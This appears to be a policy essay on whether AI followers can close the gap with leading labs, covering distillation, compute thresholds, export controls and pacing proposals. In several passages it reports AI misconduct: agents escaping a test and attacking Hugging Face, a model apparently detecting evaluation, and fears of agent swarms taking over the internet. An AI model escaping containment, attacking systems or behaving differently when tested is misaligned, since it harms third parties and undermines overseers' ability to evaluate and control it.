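A follower can also use distillation, which means asking a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Agents make this easier because they can write the questions and discard bad answers. The leader can limit distillation by hiding its model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or keeping the model for internal use. Distillation would help least with the models that leaders reserve for their own research, because outsiders cannot query them.

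Theft could close most of the gap at once rather than gradually. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies' security could not keep a determined state from stealing a model. The thief would still need the chips to run it and the skill to improve it. Automated research makes theft more tempting, because a stolen model could continue the research and the thief could learn from the logs which experiments had failed. Better security would help prevent theft, but withholding information from the public does little to stop a spy.

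Some advantages may not spread at all. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A follower could copy the method but would still lack the millions of user conversations that the leader learns from.

Automation probably makes it easier for followers to copy what leading companies release, but also gives those companies more reason to release less. The net effect on followers therefore depends heavily on how long leading companies keep their best models to themselves.

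### Falling compute requirements

Followers also benefit because a model of a given ability takes less compute to train every year. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though their range was wide, from 5 to 14 months. A later estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the improvement at about sixfold a year, which means halving every four to five months.

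In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why efficiency gains help both followers and the largest investors. Suppose the leader can afford 100 units of compute and the follower 1. If methods become six times as efficient each year, then after one year the follower can train a model that used to require 6 units, and the leader one that used to require 600. The follower reaches the leader's original level after about two and a half years, but by then the leader can train something far better. Efficiency gains spread existing capabilities to more developers, but the largest investors still tend to reach new ones first.

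This example assumes that the leader and the follower use the same methods. If the leader discovers better methods through automated research and keeps them secret, it gets the full benefit of its 600 units while the follower still has 1.

The leader's advantage also shrinks if extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a small advantage can be enough where one side wins only by beating the other. A trader with slightly faster software can take a profit before anyone else does. Research sometimes works the same way, since two companies may find the same drug a month apart and only one will get the patent.

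### Could a lead feed on itself?

Some people expect the gap to grow without limit, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the dominance doctrine. They argue that once AI does the research, the best AI will improve fastest, so the first developer to automate research could turn even a small lead into one that rivals can't close.

The simple model can include this feedback, in which case the gap widens only if the feedback is stronger than the spillovers. Suppose each developer advances every month by 15% of its current capability, while spillovers still close 10% of the gap. A leader at 20 units advances by 3. A follower at 17 advances by 2.55 through its own work and 0.3 through spillovers, so the gap grows from 3 units to 3.15 and continues to grow by 5% a month. If the developers advanced by only 5% of their capability, the gap would shrink by 5% a month.

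Even when it is, the two measures of distance can move in opposite directions. In the first month of this example, the follower's systems fall further behind the leader's, but the time lag shrinks slightly, from about 1.2 months to 1.1, because the leader now covers each unit so quickly. The follower therefore takes less time to reach any level the leader has passed.

Compute could add to the leader's advantage, because it limits how many AI research agents a developer can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries devoted the same share of this added compute to research and their agents needed the same amount each, American developers could run about seven times as many agents on it as Chinese developers.

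Chinese models are often cheaper to run, which offsets some of this. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long hacking test cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which also did worst.

RAND's report *Decisive Economic Advantage* models how a lead could grow through the wider economy, measuring the gaps between a leading and a following economy in AI quality, AI use and hardware. A lead can compound in three ways. In an "intelligence explosion", better AI speeds up AI research. In a "development flywheel", wide use produces data that improves the AI, which encourages wider use. In a "hardware moat", income from AI pays for more chips, which bring in more income. The hardware moat can work even if the follower copies the technology fairly freely, since the follower may still be unable to afford enough hardware.

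The report covers 4,000 runs of the model, each with a different combination of assumptions, and counts an advantage as decisive if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's and the gap is still growing. Between 40% and 60% of the runs produced a decisive advantage, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment could adjust. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary by the report's author, says that feedback from AI to AI research played a part in 96% of these cases. Only 82 runs produced a decisive advantage without it, nearly all through the hardware moat. The median time to a decisive advantage was 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years with one, though some runs with one took only three.

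Each percentage is the share of the chosen combinations that led to dominance, not a probability, and a different choice could give a very different share. The model also leaves out other countries, which might sell the follower chips or form alliances with it. It is more useful for showing that the outcome can change abruptly once feedback passes a threshold, as in the much simpler example above.

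### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

The main objection to runaway growth is Amdahl's law, which implies that slow steps such as experiments still limit the pace of research, however good the AI is. In the example with feedback, the 15% would fall as those steps became the bottleneck. Once it fell below the 10% that spillovers close, the gap would start to shrink.

More compute can also bring diminishing returns. Gan assumes that a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its research speed. Seven times the compute would then make research about 2.7 times as fast.

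But a compute bottleneck does not necessarily help latecomers. It weakens the feedback that could make a lead grow without limit, but it also makes the leader's larger supply of chips more important. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, but would need only 4.4 months with equal compute. A shortage of compute could therefore leave the leader with a large but stable lead.

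A growing lead may not be decisive either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI advanced enough to overwhelm a country that has today's systems might not overwhelm one whose AI is only slightly behind. The standard for a decisive military advantage is even higher. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), AI would give its first developer such an advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that country's ability to threaten retaliation. A software company's six-month lead falls far short of that, though it could still be worth a great deal of money.

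### How beliefs about latecomers change behaviour

Leaders and followers have to decide whether to hurry before they know whether the gap will widen. Suppose hurrying would raise a developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%, but would also add 5 units of expected harm from accidents. If the winner keeps its lead permanently, winning might be worth 100 units, so hurrying adds an expected benefit of 20, which exceeds the harm. If followers catch up within months, winning might be worth only 10, so hurrying adds only 2, which is less than the harm. Another RAND report formally models this choice, with countries weighing the perceived benefit of moving first against the perceived risks.

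American policy has leaned towards the first belief. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes an executive order that promises to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and argues that governments should not give up regulation for a lead that will not last. On one measure, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Some of the narrowing on individual tests occurred because scores were approaching their maximum, which left the leader little room to improve. The lags measured in 2026 also show that followers can stay close for a long time without catching up.

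A short lead can put pressure on a leader. If its managers think that rivals will soon copy a new capability, they may rush to profit from it first, or stop releasing their best models. In the table at the start, greater secrecy widens the gap from 6 units to 12. Secrecy also reduces the leader's sales and user feedback, and makes it harder for rivals to judge how far ahead the leader is. Secret training runs are much harder to count than warships, and even a warship count can be wrong: one misreported battleship contributed to Britain's naval scare of 1909.

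Leaders can also use their lead time to prepare for the capabilities followers will have next. Claude Mythos Preview could carry out sophisticated hacking on its own, so Anthropic first gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months after Mythos Preview was announced, anyone could download a model with strong abilities of the same kind. The temporary lead gave defenders time to fix some of the flaws.

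Followers that believe latecomers have an advantage have a reason to wait and borrow. Mazarr (2026), in *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership*, describes China as a skilled second mover that did well in solar cells and batteries because those technologies were mature and widely available. Mazarr thinks slow scientific progress also favours second movers. If so, automated research could make their strategy less effective by bringing the next generation of technology sooner.

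Waiting also means missing out on experience. Eric Drexler argues in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* that only teams already working on a problem will notice when better tools have made it solvable. This resembles the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal describe, in which a company leaves a field and later cannot tell what it has missed.

Mazarr recommends that the United States act as a latecomer where China leads. It would work with allies on technologies that might replace today's solar panels and batteries, such as new kinds of nuclear power, instead of trying to rebuild a solar or battery industry with current technology. The plan avoids competing with China's enormous factories, but nobody knows whether the replacements will work, and China can invest in them too.

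A follower that expects the gap to grow without limit has a reason to interfere early. In RAND's economic model, the follower could slow the leader's AI progress and restrict its ability to expand. Doing so once the leader's income was five times the follower's prevented a decisive advantage in more than 90% of the cases driven by hardware and use, but in only 12% of those driven by an intelligence explosion. Weaker measures taken earlier worked better than stronger ones taken later. Fear of an intelligence explosion could therefore push a government to act on poor evidence, through trade restrictions, cyberattacks or even military force.

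*The Manhattan Trap* argues that this makes a race for dominance self-defeating, because a country that seems close to permanent superiority gives its rivals their strongest reason to stop it. Leaders take preventive measures too. American controls on chip exports are meant to slow Chinese developers' own research. In the simple model, cutting the follower's own speed from 0.7 to 0.5 widens the original gap from 3 units to 5. Chinese developers' work on domestic chips could reduce the effect of the controls over time.

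A leader that trusts its lead can also risk slowing down. In Gan's model, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from spillovers, which shrink as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. A leader that is six months ahead can therefore stop completely for 12 months before the follower catches up. It would have much less time if the follower did most of its own research.

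## Which actors rules would have to reach

Rules on advanced AI must cover more actors if the leaders' advantage is short-lived. If leaders automate research first and stay well ahead, the most dangerous capabilities will appear inside a few companies, which a government could monitor with a small team of inspectors. If followers catch up within months, the rules must also cover developers of open-weight models, suppliers of chips and cloud computing, new start-ups and other states. At present a few laboratories lead in automating research, but anyone can download a model that is only three to seven months behind the best public ones.

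### What leading laboratories have to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's 15 days.

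The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. But Toner and colleagues note that the act may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. If it doesn't, an American laboratory could do months of research with a model that European regulators have no power over.

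Toner and colleagues also found in January 2026 that the Californian law and the European code did little to reveal how far companies had automated their research. They suggest tracking how a company divides its spending between staff and AI, how large a task it delegates to agents, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. Companies could report in two tiers, with sensitive details going to the government and a general account to the public. Workshop participants disagreed about whether reporting should be compulsory. Some who had worked in government said that companies already shared a good deal informally, and that a strict law might lead them to let their lawyers decide what to say. Broader protections for whistleblowers would help in either case, because most existing ones cover only illegal conduct, and much of what might worry an employee is legal.

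Anthropic has shown that a company can publish some of this. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed scores for three unreleased models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models from August, September and November 2026 scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, less than the September model. Outsiders could not have learned the unreleased models' scores from the company's products.

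Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the law require regular risk reports, reviews by independent evaluators and strong security. The proposal would also let the government block the deployment of a dangerous model. That power would do little about a model a company never sells, unless the law counted internal use as deployment.

The federal government has so far preferred promises to binding rules. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" that commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White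 House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

Disclosure can also speed up followers. Anthropic gave this as its reason for removing most of METR's best evidence from the assessment of its research. If followers are close behind, there is a stronger case for reporting details only to a government, though the public then has to trust officials to act on them.

### Where to set a compute threshold

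Lawmakers need a way to identify the models that matter, and they have mostly used training compute because a developer knows it before training begins. The table compares the thresholds.

| Rule | Training compute | Size of company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | over 10^26 operations | main duties above $500 million in revenue | in force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | over 10^26 | above $500 million in revenue | applies from January 2027 |
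| EU AI Act | over 10^25 | any | in force |
| Anthropic's proposal | over 10^25 | above $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | proposal |

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above that figure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

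The disclosure covers most but not all Claude models. A commenter in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest may still exceed 10^26 training operations. SB 53 would then cover Anthropic as a company but not every model it uses.

A well-funded start-up could also reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days and cost roughly $210 million at $3 an hour per chip. A start-up that had raised $300 million could pay for one such run, though not for the many experiments that usually come before it. It would escape SB 53's main duties because it had little revenue. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $21 million.

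Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would bring in more of today's models, but models with the same abilities would soon fall below it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. On the slower estimate, in which the requirement halves every eight months, the same drop will take about 27 months. A government could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to deal with a growing number of harmless models.

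### Revenue, research spending and capability tests

Anthropic's proposal combines compute with the size of the company. Including research spending is useful because a company's agents may run thousands of small experiments that together matter more than any single training run. The proposal suits a world in which a few rich laboratories stay ahead. It would miss a small company whose cheap model had caught up with theirs, and a state laboratory with no revenue, unless the state laboratory spent more than $1 billion on research.

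OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. The figures below come from 机器之心's account. A lower loss is better, and the index is Anthropic's.

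| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. They might also use heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 to 2.67 as the underlying model got stronger. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested.

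In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that developers can game the measure but still think a limit on it would be better than none.

Capability tests measure something closer to what the public cares about, and they would identify a dangerous model however cheaply it was trained. But a regulator has to know that a model exists before testing it. Regulators could therefore use a low compute threshold to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide what else the developer must do. Kaplan similarly proposes to track loss, overall capability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much of the research is done by AI.

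### Open-weight developers, cloud companies and other states

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any safety rule has to apply before publication. It also has to apply in several countries. If the United States stopped Amazon from publishing its Ergo model, users could still download the better Kimi K3.1 Pro from China. The EU can penalise a foreign developer that offers a model in Europe, but it cannot remove copies people have already downloaded.

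Cloud companies are easier to reach. A customer who trains a model with 10^25 operations needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days, and the company renting them out will notice that even if it can't see what the chips are being used for. Someone using a finished open-weight model would be much harder to notice, since one copy can run on a small group of chips. Rules for cloud companies could therefore help identify new developers but would do little about misuse of existing models.

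Kaplan's figures make this harder too. The post by backslashN notes that Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would let developers publish their methods because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If the best models need less compute than expected, inspectors would have to monitor many more clusters.

### Export controls

Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could use controls on compute to slow their rivals in automating research. There is fair evidence that American controls have limited Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked computing capacity.

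The controls have also encouraged substitutes. One result is Zhipu's system for serving users on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and ModelBest has shown that AI can write much of the missing software. China was trying to build its own chip industry before the controls began, so the controls probably sped up this work without being its only cause. They gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

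Chipmaking equipment may be harder to replace than chips. China still cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and come only from the Dutch company ASML. IFP recommends tighter controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation.

The simple model of the gap supports acting on distillation. In it, cutting spillovers from 10% to 6% a month would widen the gap from 3 units to 5, as much as cutting the follower's own speed from 0.7 to 0.5. Chip controls mainly affect the follower's own research, so a government that relied on them alone would leave followers able to gain through distillation.

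The United States has also restricted access to models. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security. An order that broad also cuts off researchers in friendly countries and gives them a reason to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

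If a frontier model takes fewer than 10^26 operations to train, export controls are unlikely to keep a large Chinese company from training any particular model. They are better at limiting how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve. Those limits may be enough to keep a follower months behind, but not to keep it from developing dangerous capabilities.

### Proposals to slow development

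In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks if researchers used it to make models safer.

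Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, and wants the United States to keep its export controls while negotiating with China. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks. Amodei has suggested a "cooling-off period" of some days before a company uses a new internal model to improve its AI. Six weeks is a little under half of the three-month lag between the best open-weight model and the best public ones, so even one company's short delay could noticeably help followers if they kept their pace.

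Anthropic had warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A pause by one company would only change which company led. A useful pause would need several leading laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

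The most detailed plan is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would report how they use their chips, auditors would check the reports, and no more than 15% of the compute could go to research that makes AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company that uses 64% of its compute for such research would have to cut that amount to about a quarter of its former level. If research speed doubles with every quadrupling of compute, as Gan assumes, the company would work at roughly half its former speed. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too short on its own. Companies would have strong reasons to disguise their research, but Larsen and Dean argue in the full version that stronger auditing could hold errors to about 6%.

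Such a cap would work very differently if it covered only leaders. In the case where both developers have doubled their speed, the leader advances 2 units a month, the follower advances 1.4 through its own work, and the gap is 6 units. If a cap halves only the leader's speed, the follower catches up in about nine months. A follower that depended more on spillovers would take longer, because a slower leader gives it less to copy. How much time a government can gain by restraining its own companies therefore depends on how much research followers do themselves, which is rarely public.

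IFP would make any slowdown conditional. It suggests identifying which automated research poses severe risks, and moving chips and staff away from that research only if it passes a set threshold. Those chips and staff could go to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP also wants the United States to develop ways to check compliance now, including a fully verifiable data centre. Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, although checking how someone uses a chip is harder than counting chips.

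On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could cover the main leaders and the most important followers. But it would begin with principles, which a state can sign without letting anyone inspect its data centres. The United States and China have taken a smaller practical step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

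### Objections from competitors, courts and opponents of regulation

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Companies would run less legal risk if each adopted a published standard on its own. A law that set the same limit for everyone would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

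The law might still favour the companies that helped to write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's progress could protect Anthropic's lead. Its proposals would also burden Anthropic itself, and McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect it more than most developers. But Karpf's point that the leader should not decide the pace holds even if the leader's motives are good.

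Opponents of regulation also worry about losing benefits such as new medicines and faster economic growth, and about companies having to follow different rules in each state. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. Anthropic thinks Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed. IFP takes the drawbacks of a slowdown seriously but warns that governments may do something cruder, such as banning new data centres, if they are unprepared when a serious accident happens.

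### Preparing before capabilities spread

If the leader's internal models show what followers will have in a few months, a government can use those months to prepare. Anthropic gave selected defenders this kind of head start against hacking by releasing Mythos Preview to them early. Anthropic reports that the slow step in cyber defence is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. An open-weight model with similar abilities arrived five months later. If utilities updated their software once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year, only five in twelve would have installed a fix by then.

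Governments can shorten that step by paying for technical help at hospitals and utilities and by replacing software that is too old to update. For biological risks, Anthropic recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new outbreaks, and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI, so they would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out slower than its developers expect.

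They are useful whether leaders stay ahead or followers catch up. Better security for model weights is too, since a theft could shorten a long lead. Disclosure of internal capabilities also helps in both cases, because officials can watch the leaders and everyone else can learn what may soon be available to download. But compute thresholds as high as 10^26 and limits on the pace of a few companies lose much of their value if followers are close behind and outside the rules.

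Anthropic admits that plans for AI that escapes its developers' control are less developed than those for biology or hacking. It suggests building the means to detect such systems and shut them down. These would be needed for a follower's model as much as for a leader's.
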